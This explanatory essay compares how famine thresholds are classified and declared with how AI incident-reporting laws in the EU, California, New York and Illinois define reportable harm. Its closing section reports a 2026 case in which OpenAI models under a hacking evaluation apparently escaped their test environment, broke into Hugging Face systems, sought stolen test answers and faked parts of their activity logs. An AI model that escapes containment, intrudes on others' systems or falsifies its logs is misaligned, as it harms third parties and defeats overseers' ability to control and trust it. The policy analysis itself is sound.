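# Who gets to declare that an AI-related harm threshold has been crossed

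## How famines are classified and declared, and what counts as an AI incident

A harm threshold is a stated level of harm or risk at which a case moves into a more serious category. Famine has had a numerical threshold since the 2000s. Analysts in each country compare the evidence with a set of numbers, and a small international committee then checks their conclusion against the same numbers. Thresholds for artificial intelligence are newer. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving certain AI systems, and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, requires reports of "critical safety incidents". A threshold has no effect until someone finds that a case has crossed it. The system that decides this for hunger has a long record of late, blocked and disputed rulings. In AI, the company that built the model is usually the first to decide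 whether a case has crossed a threshold.

### Why the famine scale began in Somalia

Until 2004 the word "famine" had no agreed technical meaning. In *Political use of famine*, an essay for the research centre of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, Doctors Without Borders), Neuman writes that anyone could interpret the term as they liked. The US government's aid agency had founded the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, after famines in East and West Africa, to collect and analyse data on places at risk. But agencies had no common scale and could reach competing conclusions about the same place. "Donors wanted a single estimate of need," Tim Hoffine of FEWS NET said in NPR's *A declaration of famine is rare* (2025).

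The Reuters investigation *An elaborate global system exists to prevent famine. It's failing* (Masri, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) describes how relief groups in Somalia did not have enough food for everyone and had no consistent way to identify the people closest to starvation. One man, angry about his clan's share, fired at aid workers. Nicholas Haan, an American then working on the United Nations aid effort, proposed that foreign experts and Somali leaders work together to classify hunger by evidence. He and other aid workers sketched the process in about a month. Haan said that local people who had helped gather the evidence found it easier to accept hard decisions about where the food went.

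The result was the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC. The Somalia analysis unit of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) was the first to use it, starting in February 2004, according to IPC Global Partners' *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification Technical Manual* (2008). Haan called it a "common currency" for hunger analysis and also compared it to a thermometer. By 2008 eight agencies and charities were running it jointly. When Reuters examined the IPC in 2024, 19 organisations oversaw it, and it had 60 paid staff, a budget of $8.5 million and analyses covering more than 35 countries. The IPC says its analyses help direct about $6 billion of aid a year.

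### The five phases

The IPC grades acute hunger as follows.

1. **None/Minimal.** Households meet their food and other basic needs without resorting to unusual measures.
2. **Stressed.** Households eat just enough but cannot pay for some other essentials.
3. **Crisis.** Households go short of food, or avoid going short only by selling things they need to earn a living.
4. **Emergency.** Food gaps are large, and malnutrition and deaths are high, or households hold these off by desperate means such as selling nearly everything.
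5. **Catastrophe/Famine.** Households have exhausted every way of coping and still face an extreme lack of food.

The IPC calls Phase 5 "catastrophe" when it applies to a household and "famine" when it applies to an area. An area is in famine when at least a fifth of its households are in catastrophe and child malnutrition and the death rate have also passed set levels. A large number of starving people therefore does not by itself make a famine. The table of past cases in the World Peace Foundation's *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (2025) lists South Sudan in 2017 as a famine, with 80,000 people in Phase 5, but Somalia in 2022 as "Risk of Famine", with 214,000.

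"Risk of famine" also has a technical meaning. A projection describes what analysts think is most likely to happen, whereas a risk of famine describes a worse scenario that still has a realistic chance of happening. The IPC (2024) states in its famine factsheet that a risk of famine is not a classification. On 12 October 2026, for example, the IPC warned of a growing risk of famine across parts of Darfur and Kordofan in Sudan, in an alert that the World Health Organization relayed through allAfrica (2026). In November the IPC's *Somalia* (2026) update withdrew the risk-of-famine warning for displaced people around the town of Baidoa because the severe flooding in the worst-case scenario had not come, though those people were still in Phase 4.

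### One case, from survey to finding

Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in North Darfur, Sudan, held about 500,000 people in 2024. Its case passed through each stage of the system.

The first stage is collecting data, for which the IPC relies on relief organisations and government agencies on the ground, as UN News' *What is famine?* explains. In January 2024 MSF measured the upper arms of 659 randomly chosen children in Zamzam and found that almost 25% were acutely malnourished. The famine threshold on that measure is 15%. MSF also found alarming death rates in the wider population. In March and early April it screened more than 4,000 further children and found that a third were malnourished.

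In most countries, a technical working group then classifies the situation. The IPC's technical manual says that the government hosts this group "where feasible", and that its members usually come from the government, UN agencies and non-governmental organisations. They weigh surveys, prices, harvests and any other available evidence, and have to agree on a phase for each area. A government official heads the group almost everywhere. Gaza has been an exception, because no group existed there when the war began in 2023 and the IPC set one up under its own staff. For Zamzam, there were two analyses to consider, one by Sudan's working group and one by FEWS NET, according to the Food Security Portal's *Famine Plausible in Parts of Sudan, According to IPC Famine Review Committee*.

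No famine classification can go out on a working group's word alone. It must first go to the Famine Review Committee, a panel of four to six independent specialists in food security and nutrition, by the count in FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)*. The members serve as volunteers. A review begins in one of four ways:

- the working group concludes that an area is in famine;
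- the members of the group cannot agree on whether it is;
- the IPC's central office is worried about conditions;
- one of the IPC's partner organisations formally asks for a review.

A preparation team then reviews the evidence and lists the points in doubt. The committee assesses how much direct evidence there is on food, malnutrition and deaths, and how reliable it is, but runs no survey of its own. It decides only whether a famine classification is plausible on the available evidence. FEWS NET says the process usually takes two to three weeks. A 2022 review for Somalia took slightly longer. The Feinstein International Center's *Dan Maxwell and Famine Review Committee Activated on Somalia* (2022) records that the working group requested the review on 5 August and the committee finished on 1 September. The committee agreed with the group's draft, which put the areas under review in Phase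 4 and judged famine likely from October.

The committee concluded in July 2024 that famine was under way in Zamzam, and the IPC announced it in August. The committee cited, among other evidence, a Reuters count of new graves based on satellite images.

The committee's findings go to the working group, the IPC's steering committee and the national government, and are then published on the IPC's website. The working group may still adjust its final analysis. The committee can formally review the working group's classification but cannot impose its own, though outsiders treat its published report as definitive.

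The last step, declaration, did not follow the standard process in Zamzam. Sudan's government rejected the MSF survey and firmly opposed declaring a famine, so the finding that reached the public worldwide came from the committee.

### Classification and declaration

Accounts of who "declares" a famine contradict one another, sometimes within a single article. NPR reported in 2025 that the IPC had "formally declared" famine in Gaza, but further down quoted Hoffine as saying that neither the IPC nor FEWS NET declares famines, and that this is up to governments and UN leaders. Santana (2025), in *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza*, says the Famine Review Committee declares them. Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives* says the affected government and UN agencies do, typically together.

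The confusion over who declares a famine started inside the hunger-monitoring system, so journalists are not much to blame. In FAO's *Q&A with Nicholas Haan, Global Manager of the IPC*, Haan left it to analysts in governments, charities, the UN and FEWS NET "to make such a declaration". FEWS NET's guide uses "declared" for any famine classification that has passed review. The IPC's factsheet is the clearest document on this point and the one to follow. It states that the IPC does not "declare Famine", but provides the analysis on which governments, international organisations and aid agencies can base a public statement.

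Classification and declaration are therefore separate acts. A classification is a technical finding on whether the evidence meets the threshold, while a declaration is a public statement by an authority that the threshold has been crossed. Detailed rules govern classification, but little more than custom governs declaration. The IPC writes that governments and agencies "have typically taken on the role", and its factsheet sets no deadline for a declaration and requires no office to make one.

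Classification and declaration can each happen without the other. Neuman recounts that in December 2023 the regional administration of Tigray, Ethiopia, declared a famine when the IPC had carried out no analysis in the country for more than two years. The administration was asking for aid, so it had an obvious interest in declaring a famine. It may also have been right, but without a classification, outsiders had no agreed way to tell.

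Tigray lacked a certifier, a person or body whose finding others accept as settling the matter. For famine, the Famine Review Committee comes closest, though it neither collects the data nor makes the declaration.

### The parties to an AI incident

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients a doctor should see first, and the system sends several seriously ill people home. The company that built the underlying model is the developer. The hospital, which uses the model, is the deployer. The patients are the people harmed, and they may not know that software had any part in the decision. A regulator is a public authority with legal powers over the developer, the deployer or both. An outside investigator, such as an academic or a reporter, may suspect a pattern but usually has no right to see either organisation's records.

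Incident databases collect such cases so that others can learn from them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes two. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, where people review each case before it is added. The AI Incidents Monitor belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In early 2025 the monitor drew its cases from news reports, with a plan to accept public submissions later. The paper proposes a standard report form that anyone could file, with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. A common form makes reports easier to compare but does not establish whether they are true.

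In Zamzam, MSF held the survey data, two teams of analysts classified the situation, and a committee with no stake in the result checked their work. In the hospital case, by contrast, the developer and the deployer hold most of the evidence, and each may be the first to interpret its own evidence.

### What the OECD counts as an incident

The most widely shared vocabulary for AI harm also comes from the OECD. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on more than 30 existing standards and laws, and sorts events first by whether they caused harm or only could have.

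| Term | Harm | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | Actual | An AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of legal protections for basic, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | Actual | The same route leads to a death or serious harm to health; infrastructure disruption that is both serious and irreversible; a serious violation of those rights; or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
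| AI disaster | Actual | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and may stretch or overwhelm its own means of coping |
| AI hazard | Potential | An event or circumstance could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | Potential | An event or circumstance could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

If one of the patients sent home dies because of the system's error, the case is a serious incident, but if a nurse notices the mistake before the patient leaves, it is a near miss, which the OECD classifies as a hazard. Under the definitions, psychological harm counts as harm to health, deliberate misuse counts as use, and several small incidents can together amount to a serious one. Harm can also occur before a model is released, for instance when a developer infringes copyright in training it.

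Unlike the famine scale, the table has no numerical thresholds. Perset and Aranda say that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. The OECD deliberately left this open so that many governments could adopt the terms, but as a result two honest assessors can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree on whether it was serious. The definitions also do not name a body to apply them.

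The IPC classifies hunger "regardless of the causes, context or duration", whereas an AI incident is defined partly by its cause. IPC analysts must also identify the main drivers of the hunger, such as conflict or drought, but these do not affect the phase they assign, except that deaths by violence do not count towards the death rate. An AI incident is, by definition, harm to which an AI system led, so whoever judges one must establish both that the harm was grave enough and that the system contributed to it. Medical records could show that the hospital's patients died, but an investigator would probably need the system's logs to show why it sent them home, and the two organisations with most to lose from the answer hold those logs.

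In the famine system, the Famine Review Committee's finding counts when parties dispute the facts or one party hides them, though governments have found ways around the committee. The OECD's definitions of AI incidents let each jurisdiction decide whose finding counts.

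## Where the famine threshold lies and why it was put there

The IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) defines the three thresholds that the Famine Review Committee applies to every possible famine. An area has to reach all three.

| Indicator | Famine level | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme lack of food | At least 20% of households | All households in the area |
| Acute malnutrition | At least 30% of children, by weight for height | Children under five in the area |
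| Deaths | At least 2 per 10,000 people a day | Everyone in the area, leaving out deaths from injury |

### What each number measures

Interviewers measure the lack of food by asking households about it. The Household Hunger Scale covers problems in getting food over the previous 30 days, and the two highest scores, 5 and 6, point to catastrophe. It is typically the only measure analysts have that separates Phase 5 from Phase 4. Other measures, such as a score for the kinds of food a household ate in the past week, put both phases in one bottom category. The IPC applies the 20% figure to other phases as well as famine, always placing an area in the most severe phase that at least a fifth of its people have reached.

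Survey teams assess malnutrition by weighing and measuring young children. A child counts as acutely malnourished if its weight is more than two standard deviations below the median for its height, or if it has oedema, a swelling caused by fluid. In a normal distribution, only about 2.3% of children would be that thin, so the famine level is roughly thirteen times the rate expected in a healthy population. The 15% level in the Zamzam case applies only to upper-arm measurements.

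The death rate usually covers about 90 days and includes deaths from unknown causes. If the overall rate is below 2 but its margin of error includes 2, analysts may instead use the rate for children under five, for which the famine threshold is 4 deaths per 10,000 children a day.

Malnutrition and deaths count towards famine only where a lack of food, whatever its cause, is a likely explanation. If a disease outbreak had made children thin in a place with enough food, their weights would not be evidence of famine.

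People usually eat less first, then children lose weight, then deaths rise. A famine classification requires all three indicators, so analysts cannot find that a famine has begun until the slowest one reaches its threshold. According to the World Peace Foundation's table of cases, 30% of Gaza's population was in Phase 5 in March 2024, well above the 20% level. The committee projected that famine was imminent in the north but did not find that it was already happening.

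### How many deaths the threshold allows

In a camp of 500,000 people, about the size of Zamzam in 2024, the famine threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people a day comes to 100 deaths a day, or 9,000 over a 90-day survey period. If 99 people die each day instead, the total is 8,910 and the camp is not in famine, however bad the other two indicators are. It is in Phase 4, for which the range of death rates starts at 50 a day in a camp of that size.

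The smallest population the IPC will classify as being in famine is 10,000. At that size, two deaths a day are enough, or 180 over the same 90 days. A small district can therefore be in famine after 180 deaths while a large camp is not in famine after nearly 9,000. This difference is intended, because the threshold measures how likely a person in a given place is to die. At two deaths per 10,000 a day, 7.3% of the population would die in a year.

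### Where the numbers came from

The distinction between a famine's severity and its size goes back to a 2004 article, *Famine intensity and magnitude scales*, published when the IPC was just starting in Somalia. In it, Howe and Devereux proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of famine with two graded scales, one for intensity (the severity of a crisis at one place and time) and one for magnitude (its total impact). They also wanted fixed criteria in place of case-by-case judgement, to make responses more proportionate and people easier to hold to account. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Can we Compare Famines?*, these scales were the prototype for later measures.

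The IPC adopted the graded scale and the fixed criteria, but its phases measure only intensity. It separately publishes the number of people in each phase, which indicates magnitude. The early IPC also considered many more outcomes than the three used in the famine test now. In the 2008 edition of the manual, which FAO published, each phase had a long list of "reference outcomes" that included stunting, disease, access to water and civil security as well as deaths and wasting.

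The IPC credits its malnutrition and death levels to guidance from the World Health Organization and a 2009 review of nutrition and mortality indicators, so Howe and Devereux seem to have supplied the design more than the particular figures. Nothing changes in a child's body when the local malnutrition rate goes from 29% to 30%. The World Peace Foundation reports that the people who run the monitoring systems readily call famine an arbitrary threshold.

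The IPC put the line roughly where it is because it wanted to inform decisions while a crisis was still going on, rather than rank famines afterwards. Our World in Data's *What does a famine declaration declare?* quotes the IPC's explanation that the thresholds "signify the beginning of famine stages". Even so, the manual acknowledges that any response to a famine classification comes after many people have died.

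### How the boundary changes the answer

South Sudan in 2017 is the standard example of intensity and magnitude moving in opposite directions. The UN declared famine in parts of Unity State in February, aid arrived, and by May no area met the famine criteria. Yet hunger became more widespread over the same months. According to Our World in Data, the share of people in Phase 3 or worse rose from 32.3% in January to 45.2% in May nationally, and from 54.7% to 58.7% in Unity State.

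All three indicators are rates, so whether they reach the famine threshold depends on whom the analysts include. If the camp of 500,000 has 100 deaths a day, its death rate is at the famine level. But if the camp lies in a district with another 500,000 people, of whom 20 die each day, the rate for the whole district is 1.2 per 10,000, which is in the Phase 4 range. The dilution is far greater for a whole country. In May 2026 nearly 19.5 million people in Sudan, more than 40% of the population, faced high levels of acute food insecurity, but only 135,000 of them were in Phase 5, according to the Associated Press' *Sudan's famine risk worsened by conflict, draught and funding shortages, report says* (2026). That is about 0.3% of the population, compared with a threshold of 20%.

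Arif Husain, chief economist of the World Food Programme, told UN News (2024) that an area in famine could be a town, a village, a city or even a country. Analysts can also classify a group of households, such as the displaced people in a district, as long as the group reaches the 10,000 minimum. In El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, the IPC confirmed famine in camps for displaced people in December 2024 but not in the city itself until late 2025, as SBS's *UN-backed hunger monitor confirms famine in Sudan's Al-Fasher and one other city* reports.

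People also move across boundaries. After the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, took El Fasher in October 2025, most of the surviving civilians fled. In its May 2026 analysis, the IPC (2026) found relative improvements in El Fasher and in Kadugli, the other town it had classified as in famine. It attributed them largely to affected people leaving, some of whom had better access to food where they went. An official who looked only at the two towns might credit the improvements to better conditions there.

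The working group is supposed to choose the areas before it classifies any of them. This makes it harder to draw boundaries that produce a desired result, though not impossible, since people often know roughly where the worst hunger is. The 10,000-person minimum also stops anyone from classifying a single street as in famine. Whoever writes a threshold for AI harm must similarly choose between counting victims and measuring how badly a system affects a particular group. The second approach requires knowing how many people the system reached, and usually the developer or deployer has that figure.

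### Sudan in 2026, with one indicator over the line

In two alerts from Sudan, malnutrition alone passed the famine level. One of them, the IPC's *Famine threshold for acute malnutrition surpassed in two more North Darfur localities* (2026), published on 5 February, reports acute malnutrition in 52.9% of young children in Um Baru and 34% in Kernoi. Survey teams visited both localities in December 2025, which is normally harvest season, when food should be easier to find.

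The other two indicators were much less clear. A food survey in Um Baru found that 24% of households had poor food consumption. That is above 20%, but a poor score can mean either Phase 4 or Phase 5, so the survey did not show that a fifth of households were in catastrophe. The IPC warned of an increased risk of death but gave no measured death rate. It also said that an alert is not a famine classification and asked for a new analysis without delay.

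Nearby At Tine had a rate of 19.7%, well short of 30%. The IPC warned that conditions varied so much across the locality that some pockets might already have higher rates, hidden by the average. The committee added that the restrictions on access had kept it from determining the current status of areas where it had earlier expected famine or a risk of it. It nevertheless told the public that it judged "famine conditions are continuing", though it was not confident enough to classify any particular area.

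The next analysis, published in May, did not classify Um Baru and Kernoi as famine areas. Sudan Tribune (2026) lists them, under the spellings Ambro and Kornoi, among 14 areas at risk of famine if fighting intensified and restrictions on aid and movement continued. The IPC described conditions there as dire and probably under-reported.

The alert of 12 October followed a similar pattern. Surveys of two camps in Eastern Jebel Marra, South Darfur, found child malnutrition at 38% and 30.8%, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The second figure is so close to 30% that sampling error matters. Hunger was severe and death rates were high. The International Rescue Committee's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* put child mortality in the camps at "emergency levels". If the aid group meant this in the IPC's sense, between 2 and 4 children per 10,000 were dying each day, the range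 just below the famine level. The Famine Review Committee said there was too little survey data for a full analysis. It also called the situation "a humanitarian catastrophe, already of historic proportions".

In both alerts, the lack of a famine classification was due to missing evidence at least as much as to lower suffering. A reader who knows only that no famine was classified cannot tell whether evidence was missing or suffering was lower.

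### The argument over the death rate

The death rate is the most disputed of the three numbers. In *Rethinking current famine classification*, a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey call for a fundamental re-examination of how the thresholds are set. They object to using one fixed death rate for every population, but do not propose a new number.

Their first reason is that normal death rates differ between populations. Before October 2023, fewer than 0.1 people per 10,000 died each day in Gaza, so deaths not caused by injury would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach the famine level. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, a six- or sevenfold rise would be enough. The letter describes the death thresholds as designed for rural African settings, and deaths in a richer, urban population with good health care can rise enormously before reaching them.

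The Dutch Hunger Winter of 1944–45, when food ran out in the German-occupied western Netherlands, gives a sense of how far child deaths can rise without reaching the famine threshold. In March 1945 about 3.4 infants per 10,000 were dying each day in the major cities, four times the pre-war rate. Among children aged one to four, deaths had risen sevenfold, but only to 0.5 per 10,000. If infants made up about a fifth of all children under five, the combined rate was around 1.1, roughly a quarter of the famine level of 4. The letter also cites famines in which deaths rose most steeply, relative to normal, among children aged 5 to 14, whom the under-five rate leaves out. But in towns on the Greek island of Chios during the occupation of the 1940s, deaths among children aged 10 to 14 did not rise in proportion, possibly because soup kitchens fed schoolchildren.

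Deaths also lag behind food shortages. Dutch rations fell below 1,500 calories a day three months before deaths began to rise. De Zwarte and colleagues would like monitors to collect earlier signs, especially birthweight. Babies whose mothers went hungry in the last three months of pregnancy were 300 grams lighter than babies born before the famine. The IPC's table has no cut-off for birthweight, so analysts could use it as supporting evidence but not in place of the death rate. Birthweights would also be hard to collect where clinics have closed and women give birth at home.

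A purely relative threshold would have its own problems, though the objection about starting points is strong. Suppose famine began at seven times the normal death rate. A population of 500,000 in Gaza would cross the line at about 35 deaths a day, while one of the same size in Somalia would still need about 100, because more people there were dying before the crisis. People in the poorer place would have to die in greater numbers before their situation was called a famine. Analysts would also need a reliable pre-crisis death rate for every area, and a government that wanted to avoid a famine finding could dispute that figure too.

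The IPC already uses a relative test for Phase 4, one step below famine. An area's death rate can support that classification if it is more than double the usual level, even when it is below 1 per 10,000 people a day. For 500,000 people with Gaza's pre-war death rate, Phase 4 could begin at just over 10 deaths a day and continue up to 99, so daily deaths could rise almost tenfold without a change of phase. Adding a relative test to Phase 5, alongside the fixed rate, would narrow this range without making famine harder to declare anywhere. But the word "famine" would then mean different things in different places.

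### What makes a threshold usable

The dispute is partly about the purpose of the famine threshold. A death rate is a poor alarm because it goes off after the people it should protect have started to die. It makes more sense as a finding that governments, donors and the public have to accept even when they would prefer not to. Our World in Data notes that a simple division between famine and no famine is very useful for drawing attention and relief to the worst-affected places. Its usefulness depends on people believing that "famine" means the same thing each time.

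The threshold's main strength is comparability. Only the global partnership can revise the IPC's reference table, so a government cannot lower its famine count by adopting a more convenient definition. Each number also comes with a stated population, a method and, for deaths, a period. People can disagree about whether "many children are malnourished", but if someone has measured the children, they can mostly settle whether the figure is "at least 30% of children under five, by weight for height".

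The famine threshold makes a crisis easier to hide than to exaggerate. An agency that wanted to exaggerate would have to inflate all three indicators, while a government that wanted to hide a famine needs to obstruct evidence for only one. Deaths are an obvious target, because few war zones have reliable records of them. De Zwarte and colleagues argue that the three-part test gives authorities a reason to restrict access to data. The IPC can find famine "likely" on weaker evidence, which reduces the advantage of withholding data but does not remove it.

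A threshold can hardly be both very strict and very early, so the IPC relies on other categories for early warning. Phase 4 already requires urgent action to save lives, and analysts can project a famine before any of the three numbers has reached the famine level. Paul Howe has since developed this idea in a framework, described in the Feinstein International Center's *New insights for understanding when famines begin and end*, that separates the risk of famine, the process leading to it, the famine itself and its legacy. That would let agencies name a worsening crisis without loosening the definition of famine, but it saves lives only if donors pay for the response at the earlier stages. According to the World Peace Foundation, the response is already failing by the time monitors come close to warning of famine.

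## Where AI laws draw the line, tested on one incident

A famine classification requires three measurements to each reach a fixed level. AI incident laws instead list several kinds of event, any one of which is enough to require a report, and few entries on the lists contain a number. The main laws are the EU's AI Act and the state laws of California, New York and Illinois. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI has broken out of a test environment, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

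### The EU's definition and its two reporting duties

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results:

- a person dies or suffers serious harm to health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible;
- there is a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
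- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The list closely resembles the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, except on rights. The OECD counts only serious violations of rights. As worded, the Act counts even a minor breach of a fundamental-rights obligation as a serious incident, although it requires damage to property to be serious.

Two reporting duties use this definition. One, in *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, applies to companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. They must tell the regulator in the country where the incident occurred as soon as they establish that their system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or involves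 a breach of EU law that harms people across several countries. A company that does not yet know enough may send an incomplete report first.

This duty does not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The guidance on what counts as serious is also unfinished. The Act gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, until 2 August 2025 to issue it, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Under the draft, the seriousness of property damage depends on factors such as the property's significance and whether the damage is permanent,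 according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

If a patient died in the hospital case, the death would fit the definition of a serious incident, but even after 2028 it might not lead to a report under Article 73. If the software counts as a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, presumably because medical devices have their own reporting rules.

The other duty, already in force, falls on companies with general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could spread widely through the economy or society. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). New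 models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Act sets no reporting deadline in days for general-purpose models, but a voluntary Code of Practice does. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment or a violation of fundamental rights, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They have ten days to report a death. The limit is five days for cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3 does not mention, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Signatories must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according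 to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

### One definition in three American states

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which only the most advanced reach. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

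- **Weights.** Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

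A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

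The threshold of 50 is a count of victims, while the famine death threshold is a rate. If a terrorist used a model's help to release a chemical weapon and 51 people died, the developer would have to report it. If 50 people died, the developer would apparently not have to report it, as long as the model had stayed under control and had not deceived the developer, and no one had tampered with its weights.

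A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so danger to life is not a separate ground for reporting. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) write in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the bar for reporting is significantly higher than in earlier drafts.

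The developer's report must give the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and the reasons it qualifies. The company therefore classifies the event before the state hears of it. Members of the public can file reports too, but the office has to review only those from developers. California exempts developers' reports from its public records law, so filing one does not inform the public.

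New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Both laws will take effect at the beginning of 2027 and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to Fischer and Presta. Developers will have to report the same events in all three states, but sooner in New York and Illinois.

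| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | No; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes; enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | No; from the beginning of 2027 |
| Harm required | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | The same; the Code also has a deadline for cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury through interference with weights or loss of control; or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | As in California |
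| Is risk alone enough? | No | Not under the Act's definition | Only for deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | As in California |
| Is testing excluded? | Largely; the duty covers systems on the market | Disputed for models not yet on the market | Only for deception, and only in an evaluation designed to elicit it | As in California |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
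| Recipient | National regulator | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | State authorities |

### What happened at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps without human direction) left the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

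Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and, on 16 July, disclosed that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent. The company did not then know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face said the agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said in a post quoted by DW that the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the attack was so sophisticated.

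On 21 July, OpenAI announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were behind the attack. Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

OpenAI knew of its role by 21 July. If all the laws had been in force and covered the event, a report would have been due by 24 July under the 72-hour rule, by 26 July under the Code's limit for cybersecurity breaches and by 5 August in California. The deadlines run from the moment a company becomes aware, so they would be earlier if OpenAI found out before 21 July, and a regulator would have to establish when it did.

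The outside investigation could not settle this. OpenAI gave access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI research centre, which published their report in late August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they also agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards were, how far the security failures went, or how well it investigated and fixed them. They also could not examine whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew, and when.

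The investigators still learned more than the public could have from OpenAI's announcement alone. But they were there by invitation, and the company under investigation had helped choose the questions.

### Why California required no report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Office of Emergency Services, told a state legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

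Snow's conclusion is easy to follow for most of the law's list. The attack did not kill or injure anyone, which rules out the entries on model weights and loss of control, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The only entry left is deception, which Arnold and Llerena break into three conditions. An event must meet all three.

One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But in July, Arnold and Llerena also thought the agents might simply have used every means available, and no public evidence at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigators later reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That is stronger evidence of deception, but it came out after Snow had given the state's view.

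The deception must also have taken place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion appears only in the entry on deception and covers only tests designed to produce deceptive behaviour. It is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. If a model had escaped from it and someone had died, the death would have been reportable under the entry on loss of control.

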